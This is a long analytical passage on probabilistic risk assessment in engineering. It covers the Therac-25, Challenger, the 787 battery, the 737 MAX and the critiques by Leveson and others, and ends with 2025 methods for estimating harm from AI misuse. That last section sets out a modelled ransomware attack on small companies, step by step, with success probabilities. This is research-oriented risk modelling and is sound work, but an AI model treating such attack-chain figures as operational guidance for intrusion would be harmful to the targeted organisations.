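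4. They adjust these probabilities for conditions such as fatigue, stress and lack of training.
5. They combine the results into a probability that the whole response will fail.

For MCAS, analysts could have separately estimated how often crews would miss the stabilizer's movement among the other alerts, correct it only partly, or use the cutout switches too late. The FAA could have tested each of these with airline pilots in a simulator by feeding MCAS a false sensor reading.

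Even this approach might not have produced an accurate number. The National Academies warn that older methods of human reliability analysis treat a task as static, although conditions in a cockpit can change quickly and affect how pilots respond. These methods also leave out organisational influences, such as how an airline trains its crews. Newer methods that simulate the crew and aircraft together are meant to account for the changing conditions.

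The National Academies also criticised how the FAA estimates conditional probabilities in general. TARAM does not model dependence between the events that lead to an accident. For example, a false sensor reading can both activate MCAS and distract the crew with other warnings. Engineers instead estimate a single probability of an accident given the original fault, which is supposed to account for any dependence.

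That works if engineers have enough data on similar events, but for rare accidents they seldom do. The handbook allows them to use fault trees from the aircraft's certification instead. According to the National Academies, the FAA's presentations showed that it relied mainly on engineering judgement. The reviewers wanted the FAA to connect TARAM to those fault trees, as nuclear analysts do in a PRA. This would have helped little with the MAX, because Boeing had never made a fault tree for unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight.

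The FAA considers common causes of failure only qualitatively, when its review board decides whether a condition is unsafe. The National Academies recommended that the agency evaluate within six months whether it could use quantitative methods from PRA. They also asked for guidance on handling uncertain inputs. In the MAX case, such guidance might have led the FAA's engineers to show the board a range of results for different rates of crew failure, as well as the total of 15.4.

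Few people at the FAA could question an estimate like this. According to The Columbian, the National Academies found that the agency had only one recognised expert in TARAM, John Craycraft, who had helped develop it, and no formal training programme in the analysis. The National Academies recommended that the FAA train several experts and that independent reviewers check the analysis after significant incidents.

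Jeff Guzzetti, a former accident investigator who served on the review committee, said the FAA's estimates "weren't plucked out of the air" but rested on qualitative judgement rather than data. He thought the most important recommendation was for the FAA, Boeing, its suppliers and the airlines to agree on how to collect and analyse safety data. Better data would improve estimates of how often parts fail, but it would be less useful for predicting how crews will respond to a new malfunction, since no airline has records of that.

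### The FAA's response

The National Academies made 13 recommendations, with deadlines of 6 to 18 months, according to the aviation magazine Flying. The FAA said it welcomed outside scrutiny and was reviewing the report carefully. Jones told The Columbian he had heard from former colleagues that the agency was already setting up an organisation to improve its TARAM analyses.

The FAA's undated draft handbook would replace the November 2011 edition. It has sections on engineering judgement and documenting the analysis, and a step in which engineers check whether their results are valid. The basic calculation still multiplies the expected number of failures by a conditional probability, so if engineers underestimate the probability of crew failure tenfold, they will also underestimate the number of crashes tenfold.

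## Whether the fault lay in the probabilities or in how they were made

The most important figures for the four machines each depended on an assumption that later proved false. The table gives a severity class for MCAS instead of a probability because Boeing did not estimate how often a false activation would end in a crash.

| Estimate | Source of the number | Assumption that failed | What happened | Who relied on it |
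|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1983: wrong energy 10⁻¹¹, wrong mode 4 × 10⁻⁹ | AECL's fault tree, with no stated basis | Testing had left no programming errors worth counting | Six overdoses | Probably AECL's own staff |
| Therac-25, 1985: at least 100,000 times safer after a repair | AECL, probably by multiplying switch failure rates | A faulty switch had caused the Hamilton overdose | Four more overdoses | The hospital in Yakima |
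| Shuttle booster, 1985: 1 in 100,000 per flight | A verbal rating converted into a number | The boosters were far safer than earlier rockets | Challenger lost on the 25th flight | NASA's managers |
| 787 battery, 2009: smoke once in 10 million flight hours | Records of 14,000 industrial cells | Use on an aircraft was similar, and one failed cell would not set off the rest | Two events in 52,000 hours | Boeing and the FAA |
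| MCAS: "major", so at most 1 in 100,000 flight hours | A severity class | Pilots would respond within seconds and trim fully | Two crashes, 346 deaths | Boeing and the FAA |
| 737 MAX, December 2018: about 15 crashes over the fleet's life | The FAA's TARAM analysis | Only 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond properly | A second crash 14 weeks later | The FAA, in judging how soon Boeing had to fix MCAS |

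### Where the errors entered

Nobody has traced any of these failures to bad arithmetic. AECL left the Therac-25's flaws out of its fault tree by assumption, which had the same effect as giving them a probability of zero. Boeing's battery analysis had a similar gap. The Japan Transport Safety Board noted that the fault tree it received did not assess the risk of heat spreading from cell to cell.

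NASA's managers let judgement override the launch records of older rockets.

For the 787, Boeing relied on a test that was unrepresentative because the battery had no ground wire. The Japanese board judged that the result did not justify leaving the internal short circuit test out of the safety assessment.

For MCAS, Boeing relied on a human response that had a long record but that nobody had tested under realistic conditions. According to Satcom Guru's *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), a commentary on the crashes, pilots of every earlier Boeing airliner could stop a runaway stabilizer just by moving the control column. MCAS overrode that cutout, so pilots also had to use their trim switches within the same three seconds. If that is right, sixty years of success on older aircraft was weak evidence about the MAX, much as the clean record of industrial cells was weak evidence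 about batteries at altitude.

The FAA's December 2018 estimate also included an untested figure for crews, but it was still a clear warning, and the FAA let the aircraft fly. Whether to accept the risk for a few more months was a policy decision that the FAA would have had to make even with a more accurate number, though such a number might have changed its choice.

Engineers could have corrected several of these errors without giving up probabilities. NASA could have used the launch records, GS Yuasa could have tested the battery while it was grounded, and Boeing could have tested MCAS with ordinary airline pilots while all the alarms sounded. Better inputs would have been hardest to get for the Therac-25's programming errors, because AECL had no record of similar programs from which to estimate a rate and did not know which errors to look for.

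### Leveson's argument against numbers for design flaws

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents with Turner and helped create STPA, thinks better inputs would not solve the problem because analysts cannot obtain a meaningful failure probability for design and software flaws. She thinks they should look for the flaws and remove them.

*Engineering a Safer World* describes an Air Force system with two relief valves. An operator was supposed to open the first valve if the pressure rose too high, and the backup if the first valve failed. When the operator gave the command to open the first valve, the indicator lights came on, but the valve stayed shut. The lights showed only that power had reached the valve. The operator thought it had opened and did not open the backup, and the system exploded.

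Analysts who did an extensive probabilistic risk assessment of this design correctly concluded that the two valves were unlikely to fail at the same time, but they did not consider a mistake in the wiring. Leveson argues that they could not have quantified that mistake, and that if they had found it, they should have corrected it instead of giving it a probability.

Leveson also objects to the way analysts combine probabilities. In the 1984 gas disaster at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, the vent scrubber, flare tower, water spouts and refrigeration unit were all out of operation at once. Suppose each was out of service a tenth of the time (an invented figure). An analyst who assumed the outages were independent would expect all four to be out of service together only 1 time in 10,000. But Leveson attributes the condition of the plant to engineering and management decisions with common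 causes, and a single decision to save money could disable all four.

Old data can also mislead. Leveson points out in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019) that companies usually build a new system because the existing ones no longer suffice. The new one has more software or a different design, and people use it differently over time, so the record of its predecessors describes a different system.

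The same article discusses an official risk assessment for an upgrade of the Black Hawk helicopter. The assessment rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, and considered only two protections, redundant hardware and rigorous software development. Redundant copies share any design flaw. Rigorous development helps programmers meet their requirements, but Leveson writes that almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements. For example, *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes* notes that the MCAS software implemented its requirements correctly, so even a perfect estimate of its coding errors would have missed the danger.

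Her advice to fix a flaw instead of measuring it is hard to dispute when engineers know about the flaw and can correct it quickly. It is less helpful when a correction takes eight months and a regulator must decide whether the aircraft can fly in the meantime. Engineers also cannot fix flaws they have not found, yet somebody still has to decide whether to put the machine into service. Ladkin (2011) writes in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* that the international standard IEC 61508 adopted the approach of quantifying risk and reducing it to an acceptable level because the previous approach, finding and fixing everything that could go dangerously wrong, had come to look endless.

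Leveson's claim that nobody can learn the failure rate of a design flaw in advance is also easier to defend than a claim that no such rate exists. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, agree that a program does not wear out and either meets its specification or doesn't. But its inputs are unpredictable, so its errors appear at random times and have a rate. The students who tripped the Therac-20's circuit breakers, for example, did so at some rate. It is difficult to learn that rate before the machine hurts someone.

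### How long a test would have to last

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated in 1993 how much testing a flight-control program would need. If a program fails on each input with probability p, and receives K inputs an hour for t hours, then

Pr(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ Ktp.

A program that reads its inputs ten times a second does so 360,000 times in a 10-hour flight. To meet a target of 1 failure in a billion such flights, its probability p of failing on any one input must be below about 3 in a million billion. A program that just met the target would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Engineers testing a single copy would wait an average of more than a million years to see one failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

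Predicting a program's failure rate by extending the trend as programmers remove bugs can still require impractically long testing. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli used, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first bug was removed and less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the fitted trend held far beyond the data, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear in testing.

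Testing takes much less time for a system that receives inputs rarely. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same calculation gives a testing time of 16 months. But Butler and Finelli warn that such systems usually need longer to process each input, and designers cannot slow down an aircraft's flight controls to make them easier to test.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993 by a different route. They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

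t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running a million more. An observer would need to see a billion hours without failure before the odds of another billion were even.

Engineers are never quite so ignorant, since they know who wrote the program and how. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether such knowledge could support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Suppose that a company's development method has produced ten programs that all met the target. If we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the expected chance that the next program will miss the target would be 1 in 12. The company's record is useful evidence, but it is much too weak to support the claim.

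Redundancy does not get around the limit either. A designer can ask separate teams to write the same program and combine the versions' outputs by voting. Experiments showed that this improves reliability, but by much less than it would if the versions failed independently. Some inputs are hard for everybody, so when one team's program fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. A designer can also try to predict reliability from measurements of the code, such as its structure or the rate at which testers find defects. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on such methods, because none then available gave results that deserved confidence.

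Computers have since become fast enough to simulate far more tests. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini say that after a billion simulated hours without a failure, it is more likely that the simulator is unrealistic, or that the program judging the answers has a bug, than that the tests missed something. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a planned British reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, a hundredth of the rate permitted for the Sizewell B reactor twenty years before.

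### Whether STPA would have found the flaws

STPA avoids these difficulties because analysts do not have to estimate how often an unsafe action will happen. But analysts can easily find the cause when they apply the method to an accident that has already happened, and the following judgements all have this weakness of hindsight.

For the Therac-25, an analyst using STPA would almost certainly have listed "beam on at X-ray strength with the turntable in the electron position" as an unsafe action, because that was the machine's basic danger. The analyst would then have looked for what prevented it and found only the software. The analysis would not have needed to identify the race condition at Tyler or the counter that returned to zero at Yakima, because an independent hardware check would have stopped the beam in both cases.

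The method applies equally well to MCAS. An analyst would ask what happens if MCAS pushes the nose down when the aircraft isn't near a stall, and a false sensor reading is the most obvious cause. Rose (2024), in *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, points out that Boeing recorded its assumption that pilots would recognise a continuous unwanted movement as a runaway stabilizer, but nobody documented the further assumption that an MCAS malfunction would look continuous. In fact, MCAS moved the stabilizer in separate bursts. Rose argues that conventional assessments list the assumptions analysts already doubt, which does not help with the ones they are unaware of making.

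STPA would probably have helped less with the 787 battery. Thomas (2018) uses the method to explain why smoke could enter the cabin. A computer was supposed to open valves and run fans when it detected smoke, but the power system responded to the battery's rapid discharge by shutting down electronics, including that computer. Each part worked as designed, but together they caused harm. This analysis concerns what happened after the battery overheated, though. Whether one hot cell sets off the next depends on heat flow and arcing, and engineers had to test a real battery to find out.

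NASA already knew about the flaw in the shuttle's joints, so it did not need STPA to discover it. Treating the launch decision as a control action, as STPA does, might have prompted somebody to ask at what temperature a launch became unsafe, but answering that would still have required a statistical analysis of the data. In December 2018 the FAA also knew what was wrong with MCAS, so STPA would have added little to a decision about timing.

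Evidence from before an accident is more valuable. Leveson describes a naval vessel with a computerised positioning system, which her group had analysed with STPA. The vessel entered service based on the official risk assessment, and within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine. She writes that the accident sounds like one of the scenarios STPA had identified. This is her own account, and she doesn't say how many scenarios the analysis contained. A long enough list will include most accidents, and whoever has to act on it needs a way to prioritise. Leveson proposes ranking scenarios by how strongly the available controls can prevent them, which avoids the need for a failure rate but still requires judgement.

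In a larger trial, experts from the FAA, NASA, the European and Brazilian aviation regulators and the UN's aviation agency applied STPA to real systems that had already gone through the standard safety process. The organisers then compared the results with problems that had occurred in service, which neither the STPA teams nor the original analysts had known about. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, report that the STPA teams found real flaws that the original analysts had missed.

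Keeping the problems secret protects well against hindsight, but that protection did not apply to the 737 MAX. Most participants believed STPA would have caught the MAX's problems more reliably than current practice, but they said so after both crashes. The main findings don't include a count of the flaws that STPA missed. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, so an evaluation by someone with no stake in the method would be more convincing.

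### The defence of explicit numbers

George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer at MIT, made the best-known reply to critics of PRA in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis 2003), published in *Risk Analysis* in 2004. He concedes that current methods deal poorly or not at all with software failures, design errors, safety culture and mistakes by crews during an accident. He credits analysts with not rushing to assign failure rates to software "based on dubious assumptions", and would rely on testing and diverse programs to protect against software errors.

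Apostolakis mainly argues that engineers who refuse to use numbers still estimate probabilities. An engineer deciding whether to add a backup pump, for example, has to judge whether the first pump is likely enough to fail to justify one. The uncertainty exists with or without numbers, but other people can question the judgement when an analyst writes it down as a number with a range. Apostolakis also thinks that no one should use a risk assessment until independent experts have reviewed it.

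A stated probability gives outsiders something to check. As long as NASA's managers said only that the shuttle's boosters were safe, outsiders had little to dispute. Once the managers put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, Feynman could show that the figure was absurd. The head of the NTSB could likewise compare Boeing's figure for the 787 battery with the aircraft's record in service. Boeing made no such estimate for MCAS in normal flight, and outsiders had no figure to check until after people had died.

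Giving a probability as a number does not always expose its assumptions to challenge, because that also takes a reader with the time, skill and authority to object. AECL listed its software assumptions in the same document as its figures, and apparently no one objected to them until after the accidents. The FAA received Boeing's battery analysis without the assumption about spreading, and the number looked complete.

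Apostolakis also gives examples in which quantitative analysis found dangers that other methods had missed. Engineers studying the shuttle's auxiliary power units had identified 313 possible failure scenarios and placed 106 on the critical items list. A quantitative study then found that 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the units' risk, and two of them were not on the list. At an incinerator for chemical weapons in Tooele, Utah, analysts found during construction that vapour could build up and ignite in an airlock. The operators added a vent and limited how long anything could stay there.

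In both examples, identifying and ranking scenarios was much more useful than the absolute figures. Apostolakis agrees, writing that experienced analysts look for the dominant scenarios and the uncertainties, and become more suspicious as the reported probabilities get lower. Some critics cite NASA's estimate of 1 in 100,000. He replies that the old studies had probably not gone through rigorous review, and that NASA did little with the numbers anyway. He thinks it is better to ask how an analysis affects decisions.

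Alexander, a computer scientist at the University of York, objects that this defence depends on telling good risk assessments from bad ones, which is itself a black art. The objection is strong, because if supporters discard every failed estimate as badly made, no evidence could count against the method. Apostolakis proposes independent review, a test that can be applied before an estimate fails, but Boeing's battery assessment went through Thales, the FAA and Boeing's own authorised reviewers.

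Littlewood and Strigini defend the use of probabilities for a different reason. Looking back in 2011, they disagreed with two groups. Some respected engineers considered probabilities for design faults a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. Others justified certifying software by good practice alone on the grounds that nobody could demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini reply that both groups must still argue about which practices lead to fewer accidents, and that such an argument is naturally about probabilities. They also consider it a benefit of the method if the calculation shows that nobody can be confident in a system before it enters service, because a government can then decide openly whether to accept the system with a weaker guarantee.

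*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which uses Challenger as an example, adds that doing nothing is also a choice. On the night before the launch, the engineers had no large statistical trials, but NASA had to launch or wait. Whoever decides in such a situation has only imprecise and disputed probabilities to work with.

### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

Both sides can appeal to the first large PRA, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. Before it, nuclear engineers generally believed that severe reactor core damage was extremely unlikely and would be catastrophic, but had quantified neither belief. According to Apostolakis, the study calculated one such event every 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years, a much higher rate than people had expected, and concluded that the consequences would often be less than catastrophic. It also identified a path by which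 radioactivity could bypass the containment building, which traditional analysis had missed, and showed how much human error and common causes of failure mattered.

Here, putting a number on the risk made experts less confident in the machine, whereas AECL's and NASA's figures had the opposite effect. A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis examined the study for the commission in 1978. The group considered the method sound and recommended using it more widely, but thought the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The group could not say whether the probabilities were too high or too low.

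In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but the control room indicator showed only that the valve had been ordered to close. Leveson points out that the Air Force's relief valves had the same type of flaw. She adds that following the procedures they had been given was one of the operators' major mistakes.

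The accident did not clearly refute the study's figures. If American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then, the chance of at least one severe core damage accident was about 5% at the study's higher rate and 0.5% at its lower one. The higher rate fits the accident better, but a single event cannot rule out either. Most of the radioactivity stayed inside the containment building, which agrees with the study's finding about consequences.

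The study was right to direct attention to human error and to severe accidents short of catastrophe, and it made experts' beliefs more realistic. But a misleading indicator is a design mistake. An analyst would have had to notice it before including it in a fault tree, and engineers who noticed it could have replaced the indicator.

### Adding the chance that the argument is wrong

If analysts cannot list every flaw, they can at least allow for having missed one. Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute propose a way to do this: Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the observation that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the accident and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

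Pr(X) = Pr(X given A) × Pr(A) + Pr(X given not A) × Pr(not A).

A report normally provides only Pr(X given A). Suppose that it claims a risk of 1 in a billion, that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the risk is 1% if it is flawed. The overall risk is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001,

or about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the analysts refined their calculation and reduced the claimed risk to 1 in a trillion, the total would hardly change. Even a report that an accident is impossible, as AECL told several clinics, gives a risk of zero only if the argument is certain to be right.

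A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flawed argument is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on getting them right. None of these figures comes from engineering risk assessments, but it would be surprising if such assessments were hundreds of times more reliable.

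Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of a flaw by looking separately at the theory, the model and the calculation. The physics behind the Therac-25 was right, and AECL's calculation presumably was too, but AECL's model of the machine was wrong because it left out programming errors.

Ord and colleagues agree that more uncertainty can generally lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it, but when a report claims a risk of 1 in a billion, there is hardly any room below that figure and a great deal above it. The correction for this uncertainty matters much less for moderate risks. A second argument that does not share the weaknesses of the first can also shrink the correction.

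The 787 battery shows how much the result depends on the inputs. Suppose an engineer had given a 1% chance that Boeing's argument was flawed and that batteries would therefore produce smoke once in 100,000 hours. The average rate would then be about 1 in 5 million hours, only twice Boeing's figure. That would have exceeded the limit, because Boeing's figure equalled the highest rate the rules allowed, but it would not have led anyone to expect two events in the first 52,000 hours. With a 10% chance of a flaw, the rate would be eleven times Boeing's.

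The formula's weakness is that it requires an estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is generally even harder to evaluate than the chance of a flaw. In their example they use 1 in 1,000 instead of 1%, which gives a total of about 1 in a million. Leveson could fairly object that such a figure is arbitrary. The formula also can't show which of two designs is safer if both receive the same allowance for error. It is most useful as a check on very small numbers. Anyone who claims a risk of 1 in a billion must also claim that the argument is almost certainly sound, or that little harm would follow if it weren't.

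### Cases known because of accidents

All four machines are famous because they killed people or caught fire. Nobody investigates the estimate for a relay that has worked for forty years, so these cases cannot show how often engineers get such estimates wrong.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Engineers estimate an accident risk of 1 in 100,000 a year for each of 1,000 machines. They are right about 990 of them, but the other ten have a design flaw and a true risk of 1 in 100 a year. Over ten years, the 990 sound machines will have an average of about 0.1 accidents in total, and the ten flawed ones an average of about 1. About ten in every eleven accidents will therefore involve a bad estimate, although 99% of the estimates were right.

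In the same example, an accident is good evidence that the engineers' estimate for that machine was among the bad ones, so looking only at machines that had accidents exaggerates the share of estimates that are wrong. It also misses most of the bad estimates. Each flawed machine has only about a 10% chance of an accident in the ten years, so roughly nine bad estimates out of ten will stay undiscovered.

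Estimates that overstate a danger are even harder to find. General Electric's pessimistic estimate for the moon landings is remembered mainly as an anecdote about why NASA gave up risk analysis. If an engineer overestimates a danger and adds an unnecessary safeguard, no accident follows and nobody has a reason to check the estimate.

Hindsight distorts how we judge the cases that do become known. Leveson quotes the inquiry into the Clapham Junction railway accident in Britain, which warned that almost any decision can look flawed in "the misleading light of hindsight". Critics who know the outcome tend to overestimate how easily people could have foreseen it. This is a reason to be cautious about the test pilot's slow response in 2012, which looks decisive now but was one of many results during the MAX's development. Hindsight is a weaker excuse for NASA's estimate of 1 in 100,000, because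 Air Force analysts and the agency's own engineers gave much higher figures before the Challenger accident.

The certification process as a whole evidently kept the systems of the 737 model before the MAX within the allowance that British regulators originally set for system failures alone, which was one fatal crash in 10 million hours. That model had about one fatal crash in 10 million flights from all causes, including weather and pilot error, or one in 20 million hours if flights averaged two hours. This record doesn't confirm any single figure of 1 in a billion, and airlines and regulators also corrected defects during those years.

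Apostolakis cites a more direct count, in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that only 1% of the violations of design requirements that nuclear plants reported in 1998 had any safety significance. He finds this encouraging, and it suggests that many design errors are harmless. But a count of violations would not include mistakes in the requirements themselves, and the MCAS software met its requirements.

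The best evidence would be studies that compare predicted with observed accident rates across many kinds of system. Leveson wrote in 2019 that scientists had evaluated PRA a few times, with poor results each time, and that she knew of no evaluation of the simpler risk matrix. Slides from AVIATE (2024), a research centre at the University of Illinois, list two evaluations, one from the 1980s and one from 2002, under the heading of unreliable results. "Unreliable" can mean that teams of analysts disagreed about the same plant, which would be a serious problem but would not show whether their estimates tended to be too low.

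Rockets come closest to allowing such a comparison, because they fail often enough for the failures to be counted, and new ones have failed much more often than PRAs predicted. The Delta, which its designers adapted from an existing rocket, did better than most. Littlewood and Strigini likewise recommend that anyone who needs very high reliability change as little as possible from a design that is already trusted.

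## Numerical models of AI risk and the assumptions they rest on

AI developers have less chance to stay close to a trusted design because they release substantially new systems within months. Most developers manage the danger by testing what a system can do and adding safeguards once it passes a threshold in an area such as computer hacking. These tests measure ability rather than harm, so they cannot show how much risk remains after the safeguards are added. In 2025 two research groups proposed ways to estimate harm. Both borrowed from the risk assessments of nuclear plants and aircraft.

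### Six steps from a test score to expected harm

The first method comes from the research organisation SaferAI, where Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each combining a kind of attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, how often they try, the probability of each step in the attack, and the damage if it succeeds.
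3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. This is the baseline.
4. Choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to indicate how much an AI system could help.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a system with a given benchmark score.
6. Combine the estimates in a simulation that gives a range for the total.

The calculation at the end is

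expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

Murray and colleagues intend the method to cover risks from hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. They have tested it in depth only on hacking, and they do not claim it works for diffuse harms such as lost jobs.

### A ransomware attack on a small company

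The same organisation modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked human experts about AI's effect on only one of them. In this scenario, a group of about ten skilled criminals breaks into a company of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in internet-facing software. They steal the company's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom.

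To estimate the number of such groups, the modellers assumed that about 700 criminal teams and individuals rent ransomware from its makers, and that about 200 of these are ten-person groups. They then assumed that 40% of those groups attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those break in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten groups, with a range from 1 to 40.

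The model's number of attempts per year draws on three calculations. The group's working time would allow about 150, past successes suggested 350, and the income needed to keep the group together suggested 400. The model uses 200, which gives most weight to the first calculation. The two higher figures both assume a 10% success rate, so an error in that rate would also affect the number of attempts. At a 5% success rate, for example, they would be 700 and 800.

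The attack then has to succeed at every step. The table gives the baseline estimates up to the theft of the data.

| Step | Most likely value | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Break in through the flaw | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Find the valuable data and backups | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
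| Gather the data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
| Send the data out | 85% | 70–90% |

Each estimate is the probability of a step given that the previous step succeeded. Multiplying the most likely values gives about 8%. Using the lowest value in every range gives about 0.2%, and using the highest gives 47%.

For rough calculations, the modellers use 10% for the whole technical attack and assume that 30% of the victims then pay. Ten groups making 200 attempts each would therefore collect

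10 × 200 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 60 ransoms a year.

At the average ransom of about $100,000 in this scenario, that comes to $6 million. The total harm would be greater, since victims also lose business and have to restore their systems.

### Adding AI to the attack

Two benchmarks link this baseline to AI. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team needed. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. The modellers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each and matched each quantity in the scenario to one benchmark.

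They then asked the experts to imagine an AI system that could reliably solve a given task and everything easier, but usually failed at anything harder. One question was how likely the criminals would be to break in if they had full access to that system. For each question, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated again. With ten quantities and five tasks, each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates per round.

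An invented example shows how the answers combine. Suppose that experts expect an AI system to raise the number of groups from 10 to 15 and their attempts from 200 to 300 a year. They also expect it to raise the chance of breaking in from 60% to 75%, and the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 65%. No single quantity rises by more than half, but the number of ransoms rises by a factor of

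1.5 × 1.5 × 1.25 × 1.3 ≈ 3.7,

and the total paid goes from $6 million to about $22 million.

To save effort, the modellers did not ask how AI would change any step that already had at least an 85% chance of success. Four of the eight steps in the table meet that threshold. If AI made all four certain to succeed, the attack would succeed 1.7 times as often, and the model would not include that increase.

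The simulation repeats the calculation many times, drawing a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges. It takes all the values in a given run from one expert, so that somebody who is pessimistic about everything stays pessimistic throughout. The result is a spread of possible totals instead of a single figure. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of groups, the average is

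(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

If the limits for the number of groups were exactly 1 and 40, the average would be 13.5, although the most likely value is 10.

This detail helps explain why AI at the level of October 2025 reduced the estimated risk from state espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies, even though it increased the estimated risk in the other seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. Some estimates reflected a view that AI tools might mislead highly skilled attackers, which is possible. The estimates with AI also had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, and this alone can lower an average. A range of 5 to 15 groups around the same most likely value of 10 gives an average of 10 instead of 13.5, a fall of about a quarter. The reported reduction may therefore be largely an effect of the change in ranges.

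### How far anyone has checked the estimates

Even the baseline rests on thin data, because criminals do not publish their failures, but some of it can be compared with outside counts. The central figures imply 20 successful attacks a year for a ten-person group. The modellers cite about 2,500 ransomware attacks in the first quarter of 2025, a rate of 10,000 a year, or about 14 for each of 700 criminal teams and individuals. Records of two large ransomware operations suggest only three to six per team or individual. The baseline is therefore plausible, though perhaps high.

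Murray and colleagues tested whether their reviewers were paying attention by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a reviewer who catches only 37% of such errors. The test also shows only that he could recognise a wrong number, whereas the reviewers of the 787 battery needed to notice that an assumption was missing from their list of numbers.

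The effect of AI is much harder to check. The modellers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. One estimated that a quantity would be a third of its baseline value with AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Experts whose answers were far from the group's average should have been less certain if they took their colleagues' views seriously. Some were, but others were almost as certain as the rest.

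For the other eight scenarios, the modellers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of the experts. They prompted it to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked for implausible results. On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the total increase in risk could be less than a tenth as large. The other eight results may be far too low if the human estimates are more accurate, but nobody yet knows whether they are. The modellers acknowledge in their methodology that both methods could be wrong even where they agree.

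Murray and colleagues want to test their method by publishing predictions before experiments that compare people's hacking success with and without AI. They also expect security firms to be able to observe some of the predicted effects. For example, one of their models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per group once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench. Such a rise would be hard to attribute to one level of AI ability, because AI systems and cybercrime are both changing quickly. Until someone has compared the predictions with what happens, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They think the results can still help to rank risks and show whether they are rising or falling.

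### Coarse bands instead of exact probabilities

The second method covers a wider range of harms with less precise numbers. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment turn this technique into a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. Assessors go through the system's capabilities, its specialised knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do. For each hazard, they trace how the system could lead to harm in society, rate likelihood and severity, and record their evidence and assumptions. The workbook combines the ratings into a report card.

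Wisakanto and colleagues think exact probabilities are out of reach where little or no historical data exists, so assessors choose bands that typically span a factor of ten. According to the SaferAI methodology, which summarises the approach, likelihood is the product of three terms:

Pr(harmful scenario) = Pr(capability exists) × Pr(misuse, given that it exists) × Pr(harm, given misuse).

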